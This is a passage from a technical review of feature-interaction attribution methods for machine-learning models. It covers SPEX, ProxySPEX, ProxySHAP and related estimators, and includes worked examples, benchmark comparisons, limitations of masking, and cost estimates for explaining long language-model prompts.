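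For short inputs, an L1-penalized regression on parity terms may work better. Kang and colleagues found that it was usually more faithful than the regressions on AND terms. They suggest that a refined version of SPEX would choose between this regression and the full algorithm based on n and the largest group size.

The biggest practical problem with SPEX is that it needs tens of thousands of model calls. Butler and colleagues tested it with smaller budgets, at most about 5,300 calls for 100 features. Even at the largest of these budgets, SPEX identified influential features better than an additive regression on only one of four tasks, the film reviews. Their own method, ProxySPEX, achieved similar faithfulness with about a tenth as many calls as SPEX. Thies and colleagues chose ProxySPEX as a baseline in their 2026 comparison on 54 datasets.

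## Fitting a cheap proxy model and reading off its interactions, 2025 to 2026

The exact algorithms for decision trees could make it possible to use fewer model calls than SPEX. An analyst can run the original model on a few thousand random masks and train trees, as a proxy model, to predict its outputs from the masks. Every interaction score can then be computed from the trees' structure without further calls to the original model. These scores describe the trees, so their accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the trees match it.

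### The four steps of ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues presented ProxySPEX, which works this way, at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

1. Draw masks uniformly at random and run the model on them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the error that the earlier trees leave. Cross-validation chooses between 500 and 5,000 trees, and between a depth of 3, 5 or no limit.
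3. Extract the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest.
4. Refit those coefficients by regression on the same masks, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

The third step uses a recursion that *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) applies to Shapley values. It starts at the leaves, where the empty group has the only coefficient, equal to the leaf's value. At a split on feature i, let L and R be a group's coefficients in the "absent" and "present" branches. The group's new coefficient is (L + R)/2, and the coefficient of the group with i added is (L − R)/2.

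For example, suppose a tree splits on feature 1 and then on feature 2, and outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise.

| Group | Coefficient at the split on feature 2 | Coefficient for the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| {2} | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| {1} | – | −0.25 |
| {1,2} | – | 0.25 |

The Banzhaf interaction index of the pair is 4 × 0.25 = 1, as it should be for an AND term of 1.

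Each split can double the combined number of groups in its two branches, so a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d non-zero coefficients. For 500 trees of depth 5, the limit is 512,000. Gorji and colleagues note that real trees can have fewer, because some are unbalanced and some coefficients cancel. ProxySPEX can drop most of the coefficients, since about 200 are enough for film reviews and image captions.

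### The hierarchy assumption

Unlike SPEX, ProxySPEX relies on interactions being hierarchical, which Butler and colleagues define as important large groups having important subsets. They measure this with the direct subset rate, starting from a list of the groups with the largest Fourier coefficients. For each group in the list, they remove one member at a time and calculate the share of the resulting smaller groups that are also in the list. The direct subset rate is the average of these shares, with the empty group's share counted as 1.

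Suppose the list contains {1}, {2}, {1,3} and the empty group. Removing the only member of {1} or {2} leaves the empty group, which is in the list, so both score 1. Removing feature 3 from {1,3} leaves {1}, which is in the list, but removing feature 1 leaves {3}, which isn't, so {1,3} scores 0.5. The empty group also scores 1, so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

Butler and colleagues took 20 inputs from a film-review task and an image-captioning task and ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9. The direct subset rate was above 80% for lists of various lengths. Single features can inflate this rate, because each one scores 1 whenever the empty group is in the list. For example, a list with the empty group, 39 single features and ten larger groups has a rate of at least 80% even if none of the larger groups has a direct subset in the list. The share of groups that can be built from the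 empty group one feature at a time, with every intermediate group in the list, was close to 100%, which answers most of this objection. The strictest measure, which requires every subset of a group to be in the list, fell somewhat as the lists grew longer.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect hierarchy, which is that an AND term spreads equally over the parity terms of all its subsets. A model made of a few AND terms therefore has hierarchical Fourier coefficients unless overlapping terms cancel. The measurements cover only DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which generates text, although the paper presents hierarchy as a property of large language models.

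### Why boosted trees suit hierarchical functions

A tree-fitting algorithm is greedy: it chooses each split for the immediate reduction in error. Butler and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Tan and colleagues that this procedure learns "staircase" functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The table compares this staircase with a pure parity, x₁x₂x₃, when each x is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Splits made so far | Variance left, staircase | Variance left, pure parity |
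|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 |
| feature 1 | 2 | 1 |
| features 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| features 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the staircase, every split reduces the error. Feature 2 is useless at first, because the average output is zero whatever its value, but it becomes useful once the tree has split on feature 1. In the pure parity, the first two splits don't reduce the error, so splitting on feature 1 is no better than splitting on an irrelevant feature. Among hundreds of features, the algorithm would find the three relevant ones only by luck.

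Simulations by Butler and colleagues support this. They drew ten random groups of five features and gave coefficients to the groups and all their subsets. Boosted trees fitted the resulting function far better than a linear model, random forests or neural networks. Random forests do worse because they average trees that are each fitted to the whole function, while boosting can assign different staircases to different trees. When only the ten groups had coefficients, the boosted trees did badly. SPEX does not need the subsets to have coefficients, and ten isolated groups of five are close to its ideal case.

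Pure parities may be rare in language. Even double negation, where one negative word reverses the sentiment and a second restores it, is not a pure parity in the simplified version of "Her acting never fails to impress", which has four AND terms. When "impress" is present, the output is 0 with neither negative word, −0.80 with only "never", −0.96 with only "fails" and 1.70 with both. The average output is −0.48 without "never" and 0.45 with it, so a split on "never" reduces the error and lets the tree find the interaction.

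### Results on text and images

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with 2, 4, 6 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks per input. The last column shows the range of the largest mask budget.

| Task | Model | Features | Inputs | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 20 | 16,384–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | Llama | 64–128 sentences | 50 | 3,072–7,168 |
| DROP | Llama | 256–512 words | 50 | 16,384–36,864 |
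| Captions (MS-COCO) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 | 2,835–4,358 |

The main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the two question-answering tasks, while the appendix names one with 3 billion.

Averaged over the four datasets, the explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those from LASSO, a linear regression with an L1 penalty and no interactions. The gap widened as the number of model calls grew, because LASSO stopped improving. Butler and colleagues demonstrated the tenfold reduction in model calls relative to SPEX only on the film reviews and the captions. The reduction in running time was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. For a larger model, where the calls take most of the time, it should be closer to tenfold.

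In a second test, each method chose the features whose removal should change the output most. Interactions make this a combinatorial problem, because the effect of removing one feature depends on which others are gone. Butler and colleagues converted the Fourier coefficients to AND terms and solved the problem as an integer linear program. Removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those LASSO chose.

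Both tests leave out the regressions on pairs, which Butler and colleagues considered infeasible at these input sizes. A regression on triples among 512 words is infeasible, but a pairwise regression was possible on the captions task. Its inputs have at most 85 features, which give 3,656 unknowns at order 2, and the largest budget for an input of that size is 4,358 masks. Without a pairwise regression, it is unclear how much of the gain over LASSO came from the trees and how much from including any interactions.

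### Training images and attention heads

The same procedure works for anything an analyst can switch on and off. In one case study, Butler and colleagues used as features the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The value function was the margin by which a network trained on a subset of these images scored the correct class of a test image above the others. Each mask requires training a new network, so they reused 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained.

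They looked for training images that were redundant or that helped only in combination. For one picture of a horse, the redundant images were a cluster of pictures of dogs with similar silhouettes, as Butler and colleagues describe in a later article. The evidence consists mainly of such pictures, and the paper calls its definition of synergy a heuristic. For one picture of a frog, the images identified as synergistic were actually redundant pictures of birds.

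The other case study treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which move information between tokens, as features. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with some heads switched off. Running 5,000 masks took about two and a half hours. Butler and colleagues then used the results to decide which heads to remove. On 111 new questions, their pruned models were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random choices. Accuracy on 111 questions has a standard error of four to five percentage points, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance. Interactions were weak in the first three layers and stronger in the last three, mostly between heads in the same layer.

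### Correcting the proxy's errors

ProxySPEX keeps any errors from the trees that the refit does not remove. With enough random masks, an unpenalized refit brings the Fourier coefficients of the kept groups, and therefore their Banzhaf scores, close to the true values. It cannot restore the groups that the third step dropped, so an SII score, which combines the coefficients of many groups, can stay wrong.

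*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) introduces RegressionMSR, a more general correction for single-feature scores. The model's value function ν is the sum of the proxy ν̂ and the residual ν − ν̂. Shapley values are linear, so the model's Shapley values are the proxy's plus the residual's. The analyst computes the proxy's values exactly from the trees and estimates the residual's by sampling with reuse, as in SHAP-IQ. The sampling error then depends on the size of the residual instead of the size of the outputs. On eight datasets, with 40 masks per feature, the tree version's average error was 3.4 times lower than that of LeverageSHAP, the best earlier method. With very few masks, it was less accurate than KernelSHAP because the trees had too little data.

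In May 2026, Thies and colleagues extended the correction to interactions of any order in a method called ProxySHAP:

interaction in ν = interaction in ν̂ + interaction in (ν − ν̂)

Suppose the proxy for the three-feature game contains the AND terms of 1 for {1,2} and 0.5 for {3} but omits the three-way term of 0.6. The proxy's SII for {1,2} is then 1 instead of 1.3. The residual is 0.6 on the full mask and 0 on all others, so its SII for {1,2} is 0.3. Adding this to the proxy's SII gives the correct value of 1.3.

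We can estimate the 0.3 by drawing a mask size at random from 0 to 3, then a random mask of that size. The full mask has probability 1/4 and contributes 0.6 × 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 1.2, while every other mask contributes zero, so the average is 0.3. The typical error is 0.52 per draw. Sampling the original outputs in the same way has a typical error of 2.8 per draw, so it takes about 30 times as many draws to reach the same accuracy.

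The correction makes the method consistent. Once the analyst has run the model on all 2^n masks, the estimate of the residual's interaction is exact, so its sum with the proxy's interaction is also exact, however poorly the proxy fits. The trees alone are not consistent, because they can still differ from the model after training on every mask.

### Using the same masks twice

ProxySHAP fits the trees and estimates the residual on the same masks. Trees fit their training masks more closely than other masks, so the residuals on the training masks are too small, and so is the correction. If the trees reproduce every sampled output, the residuals and the correction are zero.

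Witter and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the masks into ten parts, train the trees on nine, estimate the residual on the tenth, and average the results over all ten choices of the held-out part. The estimates are then unbiased, and the number of masks needed for their error guarantee grows only in proportion to n. Cross-fitting was more accurate than reusing the same masks in 90 of 112 comparisons with trees, and reuse typically gave an error 1.8 times as large. Cross-fitting took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long to run.

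Thies and colleagues found the opposite for interactions, but they split the masks only once, using one set to fit the trees and the other for the correction. That leaves less data for both steps, whereas cross-fitting trains each proxy on 90% of the masks and eventually uses all of them for the correction. The two findings are therefore compatible, and cross-fitting might also improve interaction scores.

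OddSHAP does not need this correction because it uses trees only to select the terms of a regression. But with fewer than about ten masks per feature, Fumagalli and colleagues skip the regression and return the trees' Shapley values.

### When the correction raises the error

The correction replaces a fixed error with a random one, and the variance from reusing samples grows as n^(k − 1) for interactions of order k. The table shows the typical random error that the correction adds to each score if it uses 10,000 independent masks and the trees are 0.1 too high on some masks and 0.1 too low on the rest.

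| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.076 |

Trees give most triples a score of exactly zero, because the three features never occur together on a path. If the model has few three-way interactions, most of those zeros are nearly correct. The correction adds an error of about 0.076 to each of the 161,700 triples among 100 features, which can easily outweigh the accuracy it gains on the few triples that interact strongly.

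Thies and colleagues measured the effect on 32 tabular datasets. For single features, the correction usually helped. For pairs, it helped with up to 90 features if the budget was large enough. For triples, it raised the error in games with more than 30 features, even at large budgets. Their rule is to use the correction if n is below 30, or if the budget m is far above n^(k − 1).

The number of masks has to exceed n^(k − 1) by a large factor for the correction to help. For pairs among 60 features, n^(k − 1) is 60, but in the experiments the correction helped in medium-sized games only with more than 10,000 masks. For triples among 100 features, n^(k − 1) is 10,000, so a similar factor would require more than a million model calls. The same limit of 30 features applies to the Banzhaf index. Its variance grows more slowly with n but starts higher, and with 35,000 masks the correction stopped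 helping pairs at about 35 features.

The correction also takes more computation, because it has to update every group of up to k features for every mask, whereas the trees give a short list of non-zero scores.

### Reading scores directly from the leaves

For each leaf, ProxySHAP applies the closed formula described earlier for tree models to the "present" and "absent" conditions along the leaf's path. It does not use Fourier coefficients. The table compares the two methods for one full tree, in which every path has the maximum depth and no feature repeats on a path.

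| Depth | Leaves | Fourier coefficients, at most | Pairs to update, over all leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 | 4,096 | 960 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 46,080 |

The leaf formula's speed advantage depends on limiting the interaction order. A full tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, and the features on each path form 2^d groups, so listing the interactions of every order also takes about 4^d steps. For pairs and triples, the leaf formula avoids most of that work. On nine datasets, Thies and colleagues found it between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than Fourier extraction, except for triples in trees of depth 3, where Fourier extraction was slightly faster on some large datasets.

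The leaf formula also avoids dropping coefficients. The version of ProxySPEX in the shapiq package keeps only the largest coefficients, enough to make up 95% of the sum of squares. Each dropped coefficient is small, but a pair's SII adds up the coefficients of many larger groups, so the losses can accumulate. As Thies and colleagues raised the cutoff, ProxySPEX's scores approached ProxySHAP's. On an insurance dataset with 85 features, even a cutoff of 99.9% discarded more than 48% of the coefficients and barely improved the scores.

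ProxySHAP can use other proxies, as long as their interactions are easy to compute. One option is a regression on AND terms, whose coefficients are the proxy's Möbius coefficients. This regression was sometimes more accurate than the trees, but it has the usual problem of too many unknowns at high orders. The tree settings also matter. For inputs with many features, an automatic search often chose about 2,000 trees of depth 3 instead of XGBoost's default of 100 trees of depth 6. Trees of depth 3 cannot represent interactions among more than three features.

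### Explaining CLIP

Thies and colleagues also tested ProxySHAP on the image–caption problem that Baniecki and colleagues designed FIxLIP for. They used two versions of CLIP and 200 image–caption pairs with about 60 to 72 features. They estimated order-2 Faith-Banzhaf scores using between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. To judge the explanations, they inserted and deleted features in order of importance and measured the area between the two resulting curves.

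| Method | Quality of the explanations | Time for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ProxySHAP without correction | Best | About the same as FIxLIP |
| ProxySHAP with correction | No better than without it | About 10 times as long |
| ProxySPEX | Lower | About 10 times as long |
| FIxLIP's regression | Lower | Baseline |

The correction's failure fits the rule, since 60 features is well above 30. The advantage over regression at small budgets exists because an order-2 regression with 72 features has 2,629 unknowns, which 1,000 masks do not determine.

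This comparison leaves out FIxLIP's most efficient sampling method, which combines every masked image with every masked caption. With it, 1,000 calls to the larger of the two CLIP models produced about 26,000 outputs instead of 1,000. In a separate test on 30 inputs, ProxySHAP with this sampling still helped at small budgets, especially for the larger model. The R² for that test compares the errors with the squared outputs instead of their variance, so even a constant prediction can score well above zero.

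### What holds without the correction

Without the correction, the scores are exact for the trees but biased for the model, and using more masks may not remove the bias. The worst-case bound for fitted tensor networks, 2^k·ε, also applies to trees, but in both cases finding ε takes all 2^n model calls.

For the Banzhaf index, an analyst can check a more useful bound. The error in a pair's score is four times the residual's Fourier coefficient for that pair, and the squares of all the residual's Fourier coefficients sum to its mean squared value over all masks. The squared errors of the pair scores therefore sum to at most 16 times the trees' mean squared error, which the analyst can estimate from a few thousand new random masks. If that error is 0.01, the 4,950 pairs among 100 features have a typical error of at most 0.006, but a single pair could be off by as much as 0.4. For single features,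 *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) similarly bounds the change in Shapley values when small Fourier terms are dropped.

The same check can fail badly for the SII, which gives much more weight to nearly empty and nearly full masks. Suppose the trees match a 100-feature model everywhere except on the empty mask, where they are off by 1. A check on random masks would almost certainly show a perfect fit, but every pair's SII would be off by 1/99 in the same direction, and the total over all pairs would be off by 50. Drawing every mask size equally often, as ProxySHAP does by default, makes such errors much easier to detect.

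## How the estimators compare and how large an input each can handle

To measure an estimator's error, researchers need the true interaction scores, which nobody can compute for most large inputs. They therefore use three kinds of test, depending on the model and input size.

| Test | What it measures | Largest inputs so far |
|---|---|---|
| Run every mask | Error of each score, for any model | 25 features |
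| Use a model with a known structure | Error of each score, for trees, graph networks and synthetic games | 1,776 features for trained models, 3,719 for synthetic games |
| Check predictions, feature removal or human labels | Indirect signs of accuracy, for any model | About 2,000 words |

Only the indirect tests can be used on a long prompt to a language model, and their results can disagree. *ICE* (2026) studied explanations that score single words and compared their faithfulness with their agreement with human annotations. The correlation between the two was below 0.04 in absolute value for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral models.

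Sanchez and Yu ask for a stronger test, in which people act on an explanation and check the outcome. Their main example is the iterative random forest, which Yu helped develop to find interactions in biological data. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that a version of this method suggested. SPEX has no comparable result. However, a laboratory experiment tests the data and the model along with the estimator, so it can't replace a comparison with the true scores.

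### A high R² with every interaction wrong

Faithfulness (R²) over random masks is the most common indirect test. Suppose a model with 20 features adds 1 for each feature present, another 0.5 if features 1 and 2 are both present, and another 5 if features 3 to 10 are all present. An explanation has the correct single-feature effects, but its only interaction is 0.5 between features 11 and 12. Its R² is 0.97, even though it omits both real interactions and includes a false one.

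As in the earlier example with ten sentences, the R² is high because random masks rarely keep every member of the large group. On the full input, which is the one the analyst wants to explain, the model outputs 25.5 but the explanation predicts 20.5.

The pair scores are just as wrong. The eight-way term gives each of the 28 pairs among its members an SII of 5/7, or 0.71, but the explanation gives them all zero. The explanation's relative mean squared error (the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true scores) is 1.02, slightly worse than the error of 1 from reporting zero for every pair.

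A removal test would reveal the problem here, because removing any of features 3 to 10 lowers the output by 6 instead of 1. But removal tests measure only the total effect of the chosen features, and many sets of interactions can lead to the same choice of features.

### The shapiq benchmark of 2024

Researchers used to test each new estimator on a few applications of their own choosing. In 2024, Muschalik and colleagues built a common benchmark into the shapiq package. It contains 100 games, each combining an application with a dataset and a model. Varying their settings gives 2,042 configurations with stored exact scores.

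Many of the games do not explain predictions. In data valuation, for example, the features are training examples, and the value function is the accuracy of a model trained on a subset of them. Muschalik and colleagues estimated Shapley values and the SII of pairs and triples, and found that the best estimator depended on the application:

- Regression methods such as KernelSHAP-IQ were the most accurate for explaining individual predictions, explaining a model's uncertainty and scoring features in data without labels.
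- Stratified methods such as SVARM-IQ were the most accurate for valuing training data and for choosing which models to combine in an ensemble.
- SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling were moderately accurate.

Muschalik and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the number of features present affects the output. In data valuation, a model's accuracy tends to rise with the amount of training data, so sorting masks by size removes much of the variation. By contrast, a single prediction can jump when one important feature is removed, and mask size then predicts little. The data-valuation games also had more high-order interactions, which make regression on small groups less accurate.

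This benchmark predates SPEX and the proxy methods, and most of its games are small. Kang and colleagues noted in 2025 that its datasets had no more than 20 features.

### The comparison on 54 datasets

In May 2026, Thies and colleagues published a larger comparison alongside their own method, ProxySHAP.

| Explained model | Datasets | Features | Source of the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables | 22 | 12–25 | Every mask |
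| Image and text networks | 6 | 14–25 | Every mask |
| Graph neural networks | 2 | 25 and 35 | GraphSHAP-IQ |
| XGBoost or LightGBM trees | 24 | 30–1,776 | Leaf formula |

The experiments covered 30 explained inputs per dataset, with SII and Banzhaf scores estimated for pairs and triples at a range of budgets. The competitors were ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and permutation sampling. The experiments also included synthetic games built from random AND terms, with 70 and 90 features.

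The paper shows the relative errors only as plots. According to Thies and colleagues, ProxySHAP was more accurate than the earlier methods across datasets and interaction orders, often by several orders of magnitude. Among the earlier methods, ProxySPEX was best at small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ at large ones. The next table shows which method had the lowest SII error in different situations.

| Scores and inputs | Lowest error |
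|---|---|
| Pairs, fewer than 30 features | ProxySHAP, usually with its correction |
| Pairs, 33 to 36 features, large budget | KernelSHAP-IQ on three datasets |
| Pairs, more features | Mostly ProxySHAP, with the correction only at large budgets |
| Triples | ProxySHAP with trees, on nearly all datasets |
| More than 1,000 features | ProxySHAP with 2,000 trees of depth 3 |

The version of ProxySHAP that uses a regression instead of trees was the most accurate on a few datasets. For Banzhaf scores, the tree version was the most accurate in almost every case.

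Three datasets have more than 1,000 features. The largest, Bioresponse, has 1,776 features and about 1.58 million pairs. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight paths with three pairs each, so 2,000 such trees can give a non-zero score to at most 48,000 pairs, or 3% of all pairs. These trees approximate a model well if most of its true scores are close to zero. A model with many weak interactions would be harder to approximate.

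The choice of error measure can also change how the estimators rank. When Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on Shapley values, it was very good at finding the five most important of 60 or more features. Other methods were clearly better at ranking all the features, probably because PolySHAP put the unimportant ones in the wrong order.

### Objections to the comparison

The most serious objection is that a tree proxy has an advantage when the explained model is also made of trees. For each row of background data, a tree in the explained model becomes a tree whose splits test whether features are present. The value function is therefore an ensemble of such trees, which is the kind of model ProxySHAP fits.

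Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that ProxySHAP kept its lead on TabPFN, image and text networks, graph networks, CLIP and the synthetic games. The reply is convincing for small inputs, but above 35 features, every trained model with known scores is a tree ensemble. The results above 1,000 features therefore don't show how accurate the method would be for a neural network with that many features. The only text dataset among the 54 consists of 14-word reviews.

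Another objection is that tuning the trees means fitting about 1,000 ensembles, because the full search tries 200 combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation. Thies and colleagues therefore propose a fixed setting of 2,000 trees of depth 3, which the full search often chose. This setting matched the full search at small and medium budgets, but it may do less well on other kinds of data because it came from tuning on data like the benchmark's.

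The comparison may also understate ProxySPEX's performance. Thies and colleagues ran it with the default XGBoost settings so that all proxy methods would use the same trees, whereas the published version tunes these settings. This isolates how each method extracts scores from the trees, but it doesn't test ProxySPEX as its developers intended it to be used. On the datasets with more than 1,000 features, switching ProxySPEX to the 2,000 shallow trees did not help.

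No group without its own method seems to have published a comparable benchmark. Some developers of SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ also worked on ProxySHAP, so they are unlikely to have run those three methods badly. ProxySPEX comes from a different group, so its strong results at small budgets are the closest to independent confirmation. Sanchez and Yu are not independent either, since Yu co-developed SPEX, and they grade methods without measuring the methods' errors.

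### Masked text unlike the training data

Even a perfectly accurate interaction score describes how the model behaves on masked inputs, which can differ from how it behaves on normal text. A random mask of a 128-sentence prompt nearly always removes between 47 and 81 sentences, and few training documents look like what remains.

*Noiser* (2025) argues that this problem is worse for text than for images. Blurring part of a photograph leaves the rest coherent, but changing even one word can produce text unlike anything in the training data and make the model's predictions unstable.

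The effect of a placeholder depends on how the model was trained. BERT-type models are trained to fill in hidden tokens, so their training includes mask tokens, but it hides only about 15% of the tokens, while a random mask hides half. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a text-generating model that is also trained to fill in hidden tokens and learns to treat the mask token as missing information. Most language models, including the Llama models used to test SPEX and ProxySPEX, are instead trained to predict the next token, so they never learn to treat a padding token or a blank embedding as missing information.

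This can distort interaction scores. Suppose a model gives its usual answer, with an output of 1, if at least 8 of 20 sentences remain, regardless of their content, and otherwise treats the prompt as corrupted and outputs 0. Every one of the 190 pairs then has a Banzhaf interaction index of −0.05, as if all the sentences repeated each other. An exact calculation would give the same result, so better estimators can't solve this problem.

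In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce a language model's outputs on all masks. A short list of interactions can therefore summarise the masked outputs, but this close fit does not show that those outputs resemble the model's behaviour on normal text.

Analysts can reduce the problem by removing fewer sentences, because a prompt that keeps about 90% of its sentences stays closer to normal text. However, only 1% of the masks then remove both sentences in a given pair, compared with 25% when each mask removes half the sentences, so measuring the pair's interaction takes more model calls.

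### Practical limits

The table compares the main methods. Here k is the order, m the number of model calls, s the number of non-zero coefficients and d the size of the largest group. The formulas omit constant factors, except those for SPEX and ProxySPEX.

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | Model calls | Other computation | Largest n tested | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mask | None | Exact | 2^n | Arithmetic on 2^n outputs | 25 | Any |
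| Leaf formula for trees | Model is a tree ensemble | Exact | None | Nodes × scores × background rows | 1,776 | Any |
| GraphSHAP-IQ | Graph network with linear pooling and output | Exact | At most n × 2^(neighbourhood size) | Arithmetic on the outputs | Over 100 | Any |
| SHAP-IQ | None | Unbiased, with an error bound | Grows as n^(k−1) for k ≥ 2 | m × n^k | 30 | Up to 4 |
| SVARM-IQ | None | Unbiased after a warm-up, with an error bound | Usually grows as n^(k−1) for k ≥ 2 | m × n^k, and much memory | 20 | Up to 3 |
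| KernelSHAP-IQ | Enough masks to fit every group | Converges for pairs | At least n^k/k! | m × n^(2k) | 40 | Up to 3 |
| Sparse Möbius Transform | Few AND terms, in random places | Exact with high probability | s·d·log n | Decoding | 1,000 (synthetic) | Any |
| Fully adaptive version (FASMT) | Few AND terms, no noise or cancellation | Exact | s·d·log(n/d) | Subtracting found terms | 3,719 (synthetic) | Up to 331 |
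| SPEX | Few important parity terms, in small groups | None | 3,840·log₂(n) | Decoding | About 2,000 words | About 5 |
| ProxySPEX | Important groups have important subsets | None | 2 to 8 × n·log₂(n) | Fitting trees, up to 4^depth coefficients per tree | 512 words | Up to tree depth |
| ProxySHAP | Trees fit the outputs well | Consistent with the correction | Any budget, but far above n^(k−1) for the correction | Fitting trees, then nodes × scores | 1,776 | Up to 3 |

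The input sizes for SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ come from the papers that introduced them. Thies and colleagues later included all three in a comparison that used larger inputs, but KernelSHAP-IQ became infeasible in more cases as the number of features grew. ProxySPEX's limit of 512 applies to text, since its case study on training images had 50,000 features.

Running an estimator on a large input does little to show that it is accurate at that size. SPEX ran on reviews of more than 1,000 words, but nobody knows the true interactions in those reviews, so its estimates can't be checked against them. The 1,776 features in ProxySHAP's largest test were columns in a table, and the model being explained was a tree ensemble.

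### A budget for a 128-sentence prompt

Suppose an analyst wants to explain one answer to a prompt of 128 sentences, with each sentence as a feature. Running every mask would take 3.4 × 10^38 calls. With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, the formula for SPEX gives

3 × 2^8 × 5 × log₂(128) = 26,880 calls

The actual number is 31,488, the same as for 100 features. Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with 2 to 8 times n·log₂(n) masks, or 1,792 to 7,168 calls here.

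The next table converts these budgets into time, using two per-call times from the runtime comparison by Thies and colleagues. The times are for sequential calls with prompts of 3,200 tokens, assuming 25 tokens per sentence. For comparison, the table includes a pairwise regression with two masks for each of its 8,257 unknowns.

| Method | Calls | Time at 10 ms per call | Time at 100 ms per call | Input tokens |
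|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX, smallest budget | 1,792 | 18 seconds | 3 minutes | 5.7 million |
| ProxySPEX, largest budget | 7,168 | 72 seconds | 12 minutes | 23 million |
| Pairwise regression | 16,514 | 2.8 minutes | 28 minutes | 53 million |
| SPEX | 26,880 | 4.5 minutes | 45 minutes | 86 million |

At an illustrative price of one dollar per million input tokens, one explanation would cost about $6 to $23 with ProxySPEX and $86 with SPEX. Running the calls in parallel reduces the time but not the price. The provider would also have to return the probability of a given answer, and some providers do not.

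These times leave out fitting and decoding. Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP was faster than ProxySPEX when they excluded model-call time, but the difference became less noticeable as each call took longer. For a large language model, the number of calls therefore matters more than the speed of the algorithm that processes their results.

Under the same formulas, ProxySPEX's advantage shrinks for longer inputs because its budget grows as n·log n, while SPEX's grows only as log n. The two budgets are equal at 480 features for the largest ProxySPEX budget and at 1,920 for the smallest. The growth rates differ because Butler and colleagues assume the number of important interactions grows with input length, whereas SPEX's budget keeps the number of bins fixed. If that assumption holds, SPEX also needs more bins for longer inputs, and therefore more calls.

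Many current prompts are much longer than 128 sentences. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed failures of language models on four benchmarks. The inputs averaged 54 to 169 tokens for instruction following, mathematics and coding, but 12,374 tokens for GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents. If each token were a feature, SPEX would take about 52,000 calls for an input of that length, and ProxySPEX would take 336,000 to 1.3 million.

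Treating each sentence as a feature gives about 495 features and reduces the ProxySPEX budget to between 9,000 and 35,000 calls. Each call still processes almost the whole 12,374-token input, so one explanation would cost roughly $110 to $440 at the same illustrative price. Tan and colleagues avoided repeated calls by tracing the output back through the model's layers. Their method handles inputs of this length, but it requires access to the model's weights, and its input scores are for single tokens, not interactions.
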